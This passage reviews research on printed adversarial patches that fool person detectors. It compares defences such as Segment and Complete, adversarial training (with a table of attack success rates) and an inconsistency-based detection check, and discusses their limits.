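Testing a detector with an old printed patch can make it look much safer than it is. A defender testing with T-SEA would have seen one success in 120 photographs, while the worst-case patch succeeded in 115 under the same conditions. Similarly, the printed patch that failed against Liang and colleagues' defence needed only a crude simulation of blur and brightness to succeed.

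Results on digital images can also overstate how well a defence works on printed patches. Wei and colleagues tested Segment and Complete, a defence designed to find and remove patches. It raised the detector's average precision on digital images with the worst-case patch from 37.7% to 46.0%. On the photographs, the success rates of all three patches did not change, so the defence apparently failed to remove the printed patches.

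Adversarial training worked far better. Wei and colleagues retrained the detector on images containing one version of the patch and then tested it on photographs of all three. The figures are the attack success rates:

| Detector retrained with | Patch without ISP model | Random-settings patch | Worst-case patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| Patch without ISP model | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
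| Random-settings patch | 5.8% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Worst-case patch | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The defence carried over from digital training images to real photographs, and from one version of the patch to the others. It only slightly reduced average precision on images without a patch, from 85.0% to between 84.0% and 84.6%. Training on the patch made without an ISP model protected the detector about as well as training on the worst-case patch, so a defender may not need a camera simulator.

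But the retrained detectors may have learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person. They detected people better in digital images with a patch, where their average precision was 92% to 96%, than in images without one, where it was 84% to 85%. If they rely on the patch, one stuck to a lamp post might make them report a person who is not there.

An attacker could also optimise a new patch against the retrained detector. The patches in the table were all optimised against the original detector, and the three versions are probably similar because the same method produced them. The low success rates show that retraining stops known patches and similar ones, but not that it stops an attacker who adapts to it.

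Randomly changing the camera's processing is unlikely to be a strong defence by itself. It could disrupt an attack tuned to one ISP, such as those by Phan and colleagues, but worst-case training prepares a patch for a wide range of settings. Looking for inconsistencies in the detector's output is more promising. Liang and colleagues start with a small part of the picture and enlarge it step by step. Their method reports an attack if the detector finds a person in a small region but not when the region grows to include more of the patch.

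This check identified 95 of 100 digital attacks, including 47 of the 50 patches that Liang and colleagues had adjusted to avoid their first defence. It raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary pictures, and it caught all 20 video frames of people in adversarial T-shirts. It takes about 1.5 seconds per picture, which is too slow for every frame of a live video, so they suggest checking a sample of frames. They did not test it against an attacker who optimises a patch to avoid this check as well.
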